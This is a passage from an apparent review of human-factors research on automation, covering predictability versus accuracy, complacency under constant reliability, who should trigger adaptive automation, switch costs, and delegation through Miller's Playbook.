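Sarter and Woods suggest fewer and simpler modes, training in how to manage mode changes, and displays that show the current and next modes more clearly. Fewer modes would give pilots less to learn but could also remove functions that some flights need, which is a practical example of the conflict between competency and unpredictability. A clearer display could help without removing any functions, and later designers of interfaces for explaining automation took this idea much further.

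### Separating predictability from accuracy

An accident shows that a surprise can be disastrous, but not how much harm unpredictability does in general. Systems that are hard to predict often have other faults. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), people operating a robot at a distance rated one control mode far less predictable than another (2.80 compared with 6.35) and more mentally demanding (4.15 compared with 1.95). They also rated it worse for responsiveness and for their feeling of control, so the ratings don't show which fault caused the extra mental demand. To measure the effect of unpredictability alone, an experimenter has to vary predictability while holding the system's accuracy constant.

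Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) did this more directly than most in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They gave Microsoft Word an extra toolbar whose eight buttons changed as people worked. Participants saw a picture of a button and had to find and click it, either in the usual menu, which never changed, or on the extra toolbar if it was there.

In the predictable version, the toolbar held the eight buttons the participant had used most recently. In the unpredictable version, its contents changed at random. The team fixed the order of the targets and the contents of the random toolbar in advance, so that in each version the toolbar could contain the right button 50 or 70 per cent of the time. All 23 participants used all four combinations, in varying order, and clicked 60 buttons in each.

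| | Random, 50% | Random, 70% | Most recent, 50% | Most recent, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "Predictable" (rating out of 7) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| "In control" (rating out of 7) | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| "Frustrating" (rating out of 7) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

With higher accuracy, participants were about 10 per cent faster, used the toolbar more often when it could help them, and found it more useful and less frustrating. Predictability had no significant effect on speed or use. Both factors raised overall satisfaction and the feeling of control. Participants in the predictable conditions also reported knowing better when the toolbar would contain what they needed.

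Participants were faster with the random toolbar at 70 per cent accuracy than with the predictable one at 50 per cent. They also used the random toolbar more and found it less frustrating. Gajos and his colleagues had expected predictability to improve satisfaction and use more than accuracy would. They concluded that a machine-learning method that was hard to understand might still be worth using if it was accurate enough.

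This comparison depends on how large each change was. A rise of 20 percentage points in accuracy has no natural equivalent in predictability, so the experiment cannot show that accuracy matters more in general. A rise of two points might have helped less than the predictable toolbar did. The lack of any effect on speed is more informative, because random contents are about as unpredictable as possible. However, participants rated the predictability of the predictable toolbar only slightly above the middle of the scale, perhaps because they would have had to remember the last eight buttons to foresee its contents.

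Eye movements suggested a small benefit of predictability that did not show up in the times. Participants' looks at the toolbar were fruitless 41 per cent of the time when it was random and 34 per cent when it was predictable. This hints that participants used their knowledge of the rule to decide when the toolbar was worth a look, but the evidence is not firm because the team recorded eye movements in an extra session with only 16 people.

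Looking in the wrong place matters very little in a menu, because a participant who doesn't find the button on the toolbar can open the usual menu instead. The toolbar never presses a button by itself, and a wrong guess harms nobody. By contrast, an autopilot acts whether or not the pilot has foreseen it, and the pilot may need to reverse the action within seconds. The menu result therefore applies best to aids that only offer options, leave the operator's normal method intact and are easy to check. It gives very little reassurance about automation that carries out decisions.

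Earlier work on menus supports this limit. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) compared a toolbar that copied useful buttons with a design that moved them out of their menus, which shifted the remaining buttons. The moving design could in theory save more effort, but participants rated only the copying design significantly better than an interface that never changed. The paper also describes a 1989 study by Mitchell and Shneiderman in which users became slower and disoriented when menus reordered themselves by frequency of use. People coped with unpredictable help that they could ignore, but had more trouble when it disrupted the method they already knew.

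### Predictable errors in a control task

An aiming game comes closer to supervisory control. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 participants defended cities against falling missiles. A software agent moved the crosshair towards each target, but participants could take over the aim at any moment, and only they could fire. The missiles came faster in each of three 90-second rounds.

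The team varied how often the agents hit their targets without help, at roughly 70 or 30 per cent, and whether their errors followed a pattern. A predictable agent always missed in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the missile, while an unpredictable agent could miss in any direction. Simulations without human players confirmed that predictable and unpredictable agents at the same performance level did not differ significantly in how many missiles they hit.

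Although the agents were equally reliable, participants performed better with the more predictable ones, relied on and trusted them more, and reported lower workload. A participant who knows that the crosshair sits too high can lower it before firing, but can't correct in advance for an error whose direction is unpredictable.

A little geometry shows how much this could be worth. If *b* is an agent's constant offset from the target and *s* its typical random scatter, then its typical miss (the root mean square, in this case) is

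√(*b*² + *s*²)

An invented example shows how foresight can raise the competency of the whole system when the machine's reliability stays the same. One agent has an offset of 40 pixels and a scatter of 30, and another has no offset and a scatter of 50, so both typically miss by 50 pixels. If the participant learns to correct the offset, the first agent's typical miss falls to 30 pixels, while the second's stays at 50. In the game, a shot destroyed missiles within 45 pixels, so the correction would turn many misses into hits. In the earlier formula for competency, foresight raises *c*, the share of the machine's errors that the operator corrects.

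The missile game also supports the claim that unpredictability and workload are related, since participants reported more workload when the agents' errors had no pattern. The menu study found no loss of speed, but did not measure workload in the same way. The difference makes sense if the effect of unpredictability depends on whether people must respond to each unexpected act, as they did in the missile game, where players had to correct a bad aim or lose a city.

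Both experiments made automation unpredictable by making it random, which is the simplest method but not the most realistic. People cannot learn to predict random errors through practice. A flight management system follows fixed rules, so it should surprise pilots less often as they learn those rules, although its rarest modes may still surprise them after years of flying. The game's rounds are too short to show how quickly people learn such rules or how much effort it takes.

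### When consistent automation weakens monitoring

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues found that operators monitored consistent automation less well than inconsistent automation, so predictability does not help in every respect. They were studying complacency, which in aviation means failing to watch a system closely enough because one assumes, without good reason, that it is working.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks on a computer. Participants manually kept a moving symbol centred with a joystick and transferred fuel between tanks. They also watched four gauges for faults. The automation normally detected a fault, showed a red light and corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press the right key.

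Participants completed 12 ten-minute blocks over four sessions, with 16 faults in each block. Until the last two blocks, the automation caught 14 faults per block (87.5 per cent) for some participants and nine (56.25 per cent) for others. For the rest, its reliability alternated between these two values from one block to the next. In the last two blocks, the automation detected no faults.

Some participants used automation with constant reliability, and others used automation whose reliability varied. In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the faults missed by the automation they detected, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, the varying-reliability group detected more than 80 per cent of these faults, while detection stayed low in the constant-reliability group. When the automation failed completely, the constant-reliability group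 improved but still detected fewer faults than the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in manual task performance, so better monitoring had not made the flying worse.

Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted this from what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment". People form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter strengthens that attitude. Participants whose automation behaved the same way in every block could decide early that it needed little attention, while those who saw it get better and worse had a reason to keep checking.

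The number of errors does not seem to explain the result. Participants whose automation had constant low reliability saw it miss seven of 16 faults in every block, yet they did not monitor significantly better than those who saw it miss only two. The subgroups were small, so the experiment may have failed to detect a moderate difference, but the results give no sign that people based their level of attention on how often the automation was wrong.

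This experiment and the missile game also varied different things. None of the participants here could foresee which fault the automation would miss next. The varying condition made the automation's overall reliability less stable too, which kept people watching. Participants in the missile game could tell from a constant error what correction to make, but an operator cannot tell from a constant miss rate where to look, and the constant rate may lead the operator to stop looking. Consistency is therefore most useful when operators can learn the pattern of the errors from it.

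The effect depended on taskload. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in total. When participants also had to do the joystick and fuel tasks, they detected far fewer automation failures under constant reliability than under varying reliability, and the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When they only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varying.

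The likely reason is that the tasks compete for attention. A person with two manual tasks has to look away from the joystick display or the fuel tanks to check the gauges. If the automation seems to be handling the gauges, checking them less often is an easy way to reduce effort. A person with no other task gains nothing by looking away. In the 1992 experiment, participants were also instructed to focus on the two manual tasks while supervising the automation, so some of what the researchers called complacency may have been a reasonable attempt to comply.

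Faults were common in these experiments, which may explain why the single-task result seems to conflict with the evidence that people become worse at watching for rare signals. Even the more reliable automation missed a fault about every five minutes, far more often than most real systems fail. Someone who watches a nearly perfect system for months, with no other work, could still miss the first failure.

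An operator who monitors one automated vehicle carefully may neglect it after taking on two manual tasks, even though the vehicle behaves the same way. A test in which people only watch the automation would overestimate how many of its errors they will catch in actual use.

Making automation erratic to keep operators alert would be a mistake. In the 1992 experiment, varying reliability averaged about 72 per cent. If operators catch 80 per cent of the faults the automation misses, the person and the machine together detect about 94 per cent. Automation with a constant reliability of 87.5 per cent matches that only if its operators catch 55 per cent of what it misses, so the less reliable machine could lead to more faults being detected overall. But automation that is 99 per cent reliable detects more faults than either of these combinations, even if its operators catch nothing. If it fails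 completely, however, detection depends on operators who may have stopped checking. Parasuraman and his co-authors suspected that complacency would persist at such high reliability, but they did not test automation above 87.5 per cent.

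## Should the system or the operator decide when automation takes over?

An operator may not foresee a change in who is doing the work. If there is a trade-off between workload and unpredictability, operators should face more surprises when the system makes that change (adaptive automation) and more work when they make it themselves (adaptable automation). Several experiments have compared the two arrangements directly, and their results differ partly because some systems timed their help much better than others.

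### How a system picks its moment

An adaptive system needs a trigger, a rule that uses a measurement to determine when control switches between the operator and the automation. A trigger can fire too late, fire when the operator doesn't need help, or fail to fire when the operator does.

The simplest trigger for automation is an external event, such as traffic rising above a set density. The system can respond almost at once because it doesn't assess how the operator is coping.

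A system can instead track the operator's performance. Errors are direct evidence that the operator is struggling, but the system has to wait for them to occur. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* puts this delay at tens of seconds to many minutes. It also warns that a task added only to measure performance increases a busy soldier's workload.

Waiting longer makes the measurement more accurate. Suppose a symbol on a map changes every 30 seconds, and an aid comes on if the operator has noticed fewer than half of the changes. An operator who notices 60 per cent in the long run does not need the aid, but one who notices 40 per cent does.

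| Changes counted | Time needed | Chance of giving unneeded help | Chance of withholding needed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 min | 17% | 41% |
| 32 | 16 min | 9% | 16% |

Counting four times as many changes reduces both kinds of error by about half or more, but the busy period may be over before the count is finished. In the ground robot experiment by Taylor and colleagues, a delay of only three minutes made the timing of the aids no better than random.

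Bodily signals do not depend on the operator making errors, but they are noisy, so software has to average them, which takes time. Bailey and colleagues used an "engagement index" based on the power of the EEG in three frequency bands:

engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta is activity between 13 and 22 cycles per second, faster than alpha and theta. The software calculated the index over the most recent 20 seconds and updated it every two seconds. If a person's engagement jumps to a new level, the 20-second average takes about ten seconds to cross a threshold halfway between the old and new levels, and about 16 seconds to cross one four-fifths of the way to the new level.

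A model of the operator avoids this delay by predicting when a typical person will struggle, so help can arrive before performance drops. But a fixed model triggers help at the same point for everyone, including people who are managing well.

Designers can also combine triggers. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, describes systems that switch only when performance has dropped and a second indicator shows high workload. Suppose each signal detects 80 per cent of overloads and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of ordinary periods, and that their errors are independent. A system that requires both signals cuts false alarms to 1 per cent of ordinary periods but detects only 64 per cent of overloads. One that acts on either signal detects 96 per cent of overloads but gives false alarms in 19 per cent of ordinary periods. Designers who combine triggers must therefore still trade false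 alarms against missed overloads.

### Evidence that well-timed help works

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming* summarises a 1997 experiment in which Hilburn and colleagues tested an event trigger with military air traffic controllers. The trigger turned on the Descent Advisor, a decision aid that worked out the best descent path for an aircraft, only when traffic exceeded a threshold. Judging by the controllers' pupils and heart rate variability, their workload was lower with this trigger than when they had the aid all the time or only in light traffic.

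The comparison with light traffic is the most useful because it suggests that the timing of the help mattered. The reason part-time help beat constant help is less clear. Controllers may have spent effort in quiet periods reading and checking advice they did not need. They could also follow the trigger themselves, since they were watching the traffic. An adaptive system of this kind need not be hard to predict, so its success is weak evidence of how systems with hidden triggers would perform.

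A 2007 study by Parasuraman and colleagues used a performance trigger that the operator would have found harder to follow. Participants supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle. They identified targets that the aircraft had found, planned a new route when something blocked the vehicle, answered messages, and watched for changes to symbols on a map of the area. The automation could take over one of these jobs, identifying targets.

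In the manual condition, participants never received this help. In the static condition, everybody received it at a set point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, the system provided it only if a participant had detected fewer than 50 per cent of the map changes so far.

Before the switching point, participants detected changes about equally well in all three conditions. After it, they detected more changes with static automation than without automation, and the most with adaptive automation. Their answers to questions about enemy threats followed the same pattern. They rated their workload lower in both automated conditions than in the manual one.

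Participants who passed the 50 per cent mark received no help, so the adaptive condition could achieve its better result with less automation. This may be because people who were already coping gained very little from the aid and also had to supervise it. But the team did not test giving the same amount of help to participants at random, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right people. The study supports adaptive over fixed automation, but participants could not switch the aid on themselves, so whether they would have decided as well as the system remains open.

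The early evidence for EEG triggers has a similar gap. Freeman and colleagues found that people tracked a moving target better with a system that steadied their engagement, but Bailey and colleagues point out that the comparison was with a system that drove engagement to extremes. Doing better than a system designed to make matters worse does not show that the steadying system is much use. Prinzel and colleagues made a fairer comparison and found that tracking was about 15 per cent better with the EEG system than with no automation.

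### The same switches, with and without control

An experiment can show whether deciding when to automate is itself a burden only if two groups get the same automation at the same times and just one group chooses those times. Bailey and colleagues ran such an experiment at Old Dominion University with NASA funding.

Their participants did joystick, fuel and gauge tasks like those in the complacency experiments by Parasuraman and his colleagues. The participants also tried to remember the readings on other displays for a test at the end of each trial. Only the joystick task, in which they tracked a drifting circle, switched between manual and automatic control.

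In one experiment, half of the participants could press the space bar to automate tracking for ten seconds. The others had no control over the automation. Each was yoked to a participant from the first half, so their tracking switched at the times that person had chosen. In a companion experiment with different people, the EEG index controlled the switching. The system made participants track manually when their engagement fell and automated tracking when it rose. Half were again yoked, so their tracking switched according to someone else's EEG.

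The team recruited 40 undergraduates for each experiment and excluded four who could not manage the tasks.

| What set the switches | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Error in the fuel task | Gauge faults detected | Display readings recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own space bar | 73.5 | 183 | 89% | 64% |
| Another person's space bar | 60.5 | 128 | 82% | 71% |
| Participant's own EEG | 58.6 | 160 | 87% | 68% |
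| Another person's EEG | 63.3 | 146 | 77% | 61% |

Participants who controlled the space bar reported 13 points more workload than those who received the same switches (*p* = 0.016). Their error in the fuel task was 43 per cent larger (*p* = 0.002). The two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, detecting faults or recalling displays.

This is good evidence for the workload side of the trade-off. Most participants kept tracking automated for only about 7 per cent of the time. Over three 15-minute trials, that amounts to about 19 key presses, or one every two to three minutes, which takes almost no effort. The workload more likely came from repeatedly judging whether tracking had become bad enough to need help, while also dealing with the fuel and the gauges.

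The EEG experiment supports this explanation. Participants whose own brain signals set the switches did not differ significantly from their yoked partners in workload or in any of the three main tasks, so there was no clear evidence that the system chose good moments. Yet these participants reported 15 points less workload than those who switched with the space bar (*p* = 0.006). They seem to have benefited from not having to decide when to switch.

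That last comparison is between people in separate experiments, one of which used scalp electrodes. But the two yoked groups gave similar workload ratings, 60.5 and 63.3, so differences between the experiments probably do not explain the 15-point gap.

The other part of the trade-off remains untested, because the team did not ask participants whether they could foresee the switches. Yoked participants in the space bar experiment could not have known when the next switch was coming, because someone else had chosen the moment. But they could learn that it would last ten seconds, and at worst a surprise let the circle drift for a moment before they took hold of the joystick again. If an unexpected switch could have crashed an aircraft, they would have had good reason to keep watching for it, and their workload might have been much higher.

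One result from the EEG experiment suggested that badly timed switches impair recall. Participants recalled the fewest displays if they received switches timed for someone else and their questionnaire answers suggested that they were prone to complacency about automation. Participants with similar attitudes recalled more when their own EEG set the switches. The team tested many such combinations, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

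The yoked design also did not control for some possible causes of the added workload. The space bar group received extra instructions on how and when to automate, which encouraged these participants to keep assessing their own tracking and may have caused some of the added workload. Knowing that they were responsible for the timing may also have made the job feel harder.

The ten-second limit probably made the problem worse. The team chose it because automated periods in the EEG experiment lasted ten seconds on average, but a person who wants a break from tracking might prefer a minute. With one-minute periods, participants could have had the same total relief from about three presses instead of 19. The experiment therefore shows that repeated decisions about very short periods of automation are harmful, but not that user control in general is.

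Participants who used the space bar more often also tracked less accurately and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the burden of invoking automation. But people who are struggling probably ask for help more often, which would produce the same pattern. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis counted each of the 18 participants three times, once per trial, which makes the relationship look more certain than it is.

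### Steering settings and distracted drivers

Drivers had more mixed opinions in a simulator study at Delft University of Technology. In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022) varied how far the front wheels turned for a given turn of the steering wheel. To turn the front wheels by one degree, drivers had to turn the steering wheel by 25 degrees in the slow setting and 12.5 degrees in the fast setting. The fast setting helps in sharp bends but makes it harder to hold a straight line at speed.

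Twenty-four young drivers covered a 14.3-kilometre route at a fixed 100 kilometres per hour. They overtook slower cars, then drove along an empty straight road and through a series of bends. In one drive, the car changed the setting at three fixed places. In another, drivers changed it with buttons behind the steering wheel, and an arrow on the dashboard recommended a change at the same three places. In two more drives, the setting never changed.

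In the bends, drivers reported less effort and stayed in lane better when the car changed the setting. Melman and colleagues suggest this was because drivers who controlled the setting had to work out when to change it, and because some spent part of the time in the wrong one. One drove through all the bends in the slow setting. The better lane-keeping was therefore partly due to the car choosing the right setting when some drivers did not. The yoked design rules out this difference by giving both groups the same switches between settings.

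The arrow also removed much of the judging that seems to have burdened the space bar group, so controlling the setting might have taken more effort without it. Drivers still pressed the buttons more than the route required, averaging 5.5 changes compared with the car's three.

Letting the car decide had no clear advantage elsewhere. Neither effort while overtaking nor overall NASA-TLX scores differed significantly between the two arrangements. Melman and colleagues suggest that unpredictability may have cancelled out the benefit, because the car changed its steering while drivers were still weaving through traffic. For the bends, it changed the steering 100 metres before the first one. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure whether drivers foresaw the changes. Drivers could also overtake comfortably in either setting, so there was less effort to save.

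When asked who should change the setting, 13 drivers chose themselves and 11 chose the car. Twelve drivers ranked the car-controlled version first among the four drives, but ten ranked it third or fourth. Only four ranked the driver-controlled version that low. Drivers could avoid a setting they disliked in that version, which may explain why so few objected to it.

The car's trigger was also close to ideal, since the researchers had designed the road and knew where each setting would help. Melman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which operators reported more workload when the machine changed the level of automation, because they found its criteria confusing or inappropriate. Operators who made the changes themselves often chose the highest level and then had little to do, so their lower workload may have come from having more automation rather than from controlling it.

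Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested opposite approaches to what the system should do with a task once a trigger has fired. In their study, 31 people drove in a simple simulator. Six times in each drive, participants heard a beep and had to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel. An eye tracker checked whether they were looking at the road.

In the "backup" condition, participants steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then the car took over. In the "forced" condition, the car steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then they had to take over. Some partly automated cars respond to inattention in roughly this way, to stop drivers from relying on the automation too much. In both conditions, control switched back after participants had looked at the road for about 4.5 seconds.

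| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |

The car steered for 22 per cent of the time in the backup condition and 76 per cent in the forced condition. Yet the forced condition did not significantly reduce workload compared with manual driving, because the automation stopped steering just when participants had something else to do. At the worst moment of a typical forced drive, the centre of the car was outside the five-metre-wide lane. This happened partly because, when the simulator returned control, the front wheels jumped to match the position of the steering wheel, which the driver might not have been holding straight.

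Twenty-two participants preferred the backup condition, eight preferred manual driving and one preferred the forced condition. But participants looked away from the road more in the backup condition. This did no harm in the study because the automated steering never failed, but it would matter in a car whose automated steering sometimes failed.

The trigger was quick but imperfect. At the simulator's speed of 70 kilometres per hour, a car covers 29 metres in 1.5 seconds. About ten seconds passed after the beep before 90 per cent of participants had automated steering, partly because people glanced back and forth before settling on the CD player. The eye tracker sometimes failed to detect a participant's eyes, and the software counted this as looking away, so a few participants experienced switches that may have been unrelated to distraction.

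Participants could not choose when to switch in either condition, and three said they would have liked to. A driver who plans to change a CD could press a button first, but only the system can make the decision when a driver's attention has wandered without their noticing.

### Menus that people arrange for themselves

User control did better in an experiment where participants made their choices in advance. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere tested three kinds of software menu on 27 students. Each menu had a short section at the top for up to four items. In the static version, this section permanently held the items the task required most often. In the adaptive version, the software filled it with items the student had used recently or frequently. In the adaptable version, the section started empty and students moved items into it by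 clicking arrows.

With each version, students made 200 selections, took a break and made the same 200 again. They could rearrange the adaptable menus only during the break.

| Average time for the second 200 selections | All 27 students | The 22 who customised properly |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 s | 302 s |
| Adaptive | 332 s | 327 s |
| Adaptable | 319 s | 301 s |

Students did about as well with an adaptable menu, which they arranged themselves, as with a static menu that the researchers had designed using perfect knowledge of the task. Students who had already used one of the other versions were 27 to 29 seconds faster with the adaptable menu than with the adaptive one. For those who started with the adaptable menu, the difference was not significant. Four of the five students who did not customise properly were in this group. Findlater and McGrenere conclude that people may need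 to see a well-arranged menu before they understand the point of making one.

The times exclude customising, which took an average of 142 seconds. Across all the students, the adaptable menu saved about 13 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive one, so a person would need about 2,200 selections to make up the time spent customising. The researchers based the task on an office assistant's use of Microsoft Word, in which 200 selections represented roughly four weeks of work. At that rate, making up the time would take about ten months, or closer to half a year for students who customised properly.

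That benefit is modest, but students still preferred to have control. Fifteen chose the adaptable menu as their favourite, eight chose the adaptive one and four chose the static one. Six complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent. Its unpredictability made extra work for them because they had to search for items that the software had moved.

The result differs from that of the space bar experiment because the students made their decisions once, during a break, and benefited from them for the whole of the next block. Bailey's participants had to keep deciding during the task, and each decision brought them ten seconds of relief. Planned delegation also moves decisions to a quiet period. But nothing happens in a menu until the user acts, so the menu experiment cannot show whether people would choose equally well for automation that has to deal with unexpected events.

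### What the pooled studies add

In a meta-analysis, Johnson pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 and expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average improvement (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

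Trust also improved, by about 0.40, though this effect varied more between studies. Standard deviations on the NASA-TLX were around 15 points in the yoked experiments, so an effect of 0.50 would mean a reduction of seven or eight points. Controlling the space bar increased workload by 0.92 standard deviations, almost twice as much.

These averages do not show who should decide, because Johnson counted both system-initiated and user-initiated switching as adaptive and compared them with either fixed automation or manual control. A benefit over manual control may come simply from having some automation. The paper also does not list the 35 studies or give figures for how much their results varied, although Johnson promises those figures in the methods section. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an average of 0.50 describes most systems or comes from a mixture of very good and very poor ones.

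Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state had the strongest effects and those based on performance the weakest and least consistent, but she gives no separate estimates for them. She also describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which participants sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when the system reacted to their performance than when it reacted to events or they controlled it themselves. Johnson suggests that people may worry about the system taking over whenever their performance drops. Under high stress, participants who controlled the automation themselves also used more active strategies and felt more confident. These experiments are some of the clearest evidence that letting the system decide can add to workload.

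### The cost of the switch itself

Operators may also need time to adjust to a switch, whoever makes it. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, looked for this effect in three studies with 40 participants each, using a later version of the tasks in Bailey's experiments. In the third study, participants worked for 20 minutes while tracking switched between manual and automatic every five minutes, and they rated their workload every minute.

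Automation reduced workload overall, but both pupil size and the ratings suggested that workload rose for up to 30 seconds around a switch. Performance did not change significantly around the switches.

The 30-second estimate is rough because Rowan tested several lengths of time and analysed each eye separately, which increases the chance of finding a difference by luck. The taskload also changed between some of the five-minute segments, so part of the rise may reflect the new taskload rather than the switch. The switches came at fixed times, with no attempt to choose a good moment, and a well-timed switch might have a smaller effect.

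If the estimate is even roughly right, short spells of automation increase workload overall. Suppose that automation lowers an operator's workload by 20 points while it is on, but that each switch, on or off, adds ten points for 30 seconds. The two switches add 600 point-seconds, so the automation has to stay on for more than 30 seconds to reduce total workload. The ten-second spells in Bailey's experiments would increase it. This could help to explain why participants used the automation so little, but not why the group with control reported more workload, since both groups experienced the same switches.

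Some of Rowan's participants did not realise that the system had switched modes. Six people in the second study misread which mode it was in. Rowan then added more training, but in the third study 15 of the 40 participants still did not immediately notice when automated tracking had begun, despite several obvious cues. These people had also failed to foresee what the automation would do. If they had had to press a button to start it, they would at least have known that a change was coming.

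### When each arrangement wins

The better arrangement depends largely on how much work it takes to decide and how often the system gets the decision wrong. Let *n* be the number of times an hour that an operator would have to consider switching, and *d* the seconds each of these judgements takes. Let *e* be the number of the system's switches that surprise the operator, and *s* the seconds each surprise takes to sort out. Counting only the operator's time, the system should decide if

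*e* × *s* < *n* × *d*

For example, 30 ten-second judgements an hour take 300 seconds. If each surprise takes up 60 seconds, as in the earlier example, the system saves time when it causes four surprises an hour but wastes time when it causes six. This calculation leaves out the harm that a surprise or a late decision can do, which in many systems matters more than the time.

The system is the better choice when operators are busy, the need for help changes quickly, and a visible event can serve as the trigger, as with heavy traffic or an approaching bend. It also has to make the decision when operators cannot, because they have not noticed that they are distracted or have no time to respond. In such cases, it should add help when the operator is struggling and avoid returning the task at that moment, as the forced condition showed.

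Operators are better placed than the system to decide when they can make a lasting choice during a quiet period, when they differ in what they want, or when the system has no good way of telling who needs help. This is especially true if an unexpected switch could be dangerous. The case for letting operators decide is weaker if they have to monitor their own performance to do so, because this monitoring was a heavy burden in the space bar experiment.

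Johnson supports the intermediate arrangement, in which the system proposes a switch and the operator can refuse it, and would add a display that gives the reason for each change. Findlater and McGrenere suggest that software could propose menu changes in the same way. In the yoked experiment, a third group that received the same switches as proposals to accept or reject would have shown how much of the 13-point burden remains when someone else notices that a switch is needed.

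## Can delegation and transparency reduce both workload and unpredictability?

An on-off switch lets operators choose when automation helps them, but not how it does the job. With delegation, operators also state what they want, set limits and leave the rest to the automation. With transparency, the interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Designers hope that either could make automation easier to predict without using up the mental capacity it frees.

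### How Playbook works

Miller based his delegation software, Playbook, on the way a sports team rehearses its plays so that a captain can call one by name without telling each player where to run. A play in Playbook is a task such as "Overfly target", stored with its smaller tasks and the different ways of doing them. The operator and the planning software share this hierarchy of tasks, so a very short order can be enough.

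The operator can give an order at any level of the hierarchy and set limits on how the software fulfils it. The software's Planning and Analysis Component then works out whatever the operator left open. In the versions Miller described in 2005, it submitted the plan for approval before or while carrying it out.

Miller describes delegation along three dimensions. Abstraction is how high the delegated task sits in the task hierarchy. Aggregation is how many aircraft, sensors or other resources the automation may use, and which ones. Authority is how far the automation can go without consulting the operator. The operator has to set the authority for both the task and the resources. Miller proposes seven levels of authority.

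| Authority | What the automation may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting anything |
| Inform | Plan and act, but report what it did |
| Override | Plan and act unless the operator steps in |
| Approval | Plan, then act once the operator agrees |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan; the operator decides what to do and who does it |
| Monitor | Watch the operator plan and act, and suggest improvements |
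| None | Nothing, because the operator keeps the task |

Monitor reverses the usual order, with the operator planning first and the software commenting afterwards. This adds work, because the operator still does all the planning and must also read the comments. But the software cannot act unexpectedly and may catch a mistake, so Monitor could raise competency without making the system harder to predict.

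Choosing a level of authority for every task and aircraft would itself take effort, so Miller suggests defaults. A policy might allow the software no more than Approval authority for any task that releases a weapon. If the operator cannot inspect individual flight control commands, the software needs Full or Inform authority over them.

Much of this was still a proposal in 2005. Playbook had mainly varied abstraction, the level at which operators gave their orders. It had largely kept authority constant and let the automation use any equipment it had access to.

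### Ordering "Overfly target" at three levels

An example with invented figures shows what an operator gains and gives up at each level. Suppose most orders take 10 seconds to give, but a waypoint takes 15 because the operator has to find it on the map. The software may have to choose whether to launch an aircraft or requisition one (two options), which aircraft to use (four), which route to fly (eight) and from which direction to photograph the target (four). If the operator considers all the options equally likely and the choices are independent, the four choices carry 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits of uncertainty, or 8 bits in total.

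At the highest level, the operator orders "Overfly" and is free after ten seconds, but cannot foresee any of the four choices. At the middle level, the operator orders a take-off, the flight to the target, the photograph and the closing task in turn. This takes 40 seconds and settles only the first choice, because the software still picks the aircraft, the route and the direction of the photograph. At the lowest level, the operator replaces the order to fly to the target with six waypoints, which brings the total time to 120 seconds and also settles the route.

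| Order | Operator's time | Unforeseen bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Overfly" | 10 s | 8 |
| Four separate tasks | 40 s | 7 |
| Three tasks and six waypoints | 120 s | 4 |
| "Overfly" with two limits | 20 s | 5 |
| "Overfly", with approval of the plan | 30 s | 0 |

The middle level takes 30 extra seconds to remove only one bit. Its main benefit, which the table does not show, is that the operator decides when each stage starts and can keep the aircraft on the ground if the weather changes. But the operator also has to return at the right moment for each stage, which may be difficult while supervising other aircraft.

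Setting limits takes much less time. Suppose the operator orders "Overfly", requires the software to use one of the company's own two aircraft, and tells it to stay west of the river, which rules out all but two routes. At five seconds per limit, the order takes 20 seconds and leaves 5 bits unforeseen. The operator has ruled out the options that matter without choosing among the rest, and may not care which of the two aircraft flies.

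Approval does best in the table because the operator sees the whole plan before anything happens. This assumes that the operator is free when the plan arrives and can understand it within 20 seconds. Limits also help, since the operator is less likely to reject a plan that stays within them.

All of this depends on the software interpreting an order as the operator meant it. An operator who says "stay west of the river" may mean for the whole mission, while the software applies the limit only to the flight out. The aircraft then crosses the river on its way home, which surprises the operator more than if there had been no limit.

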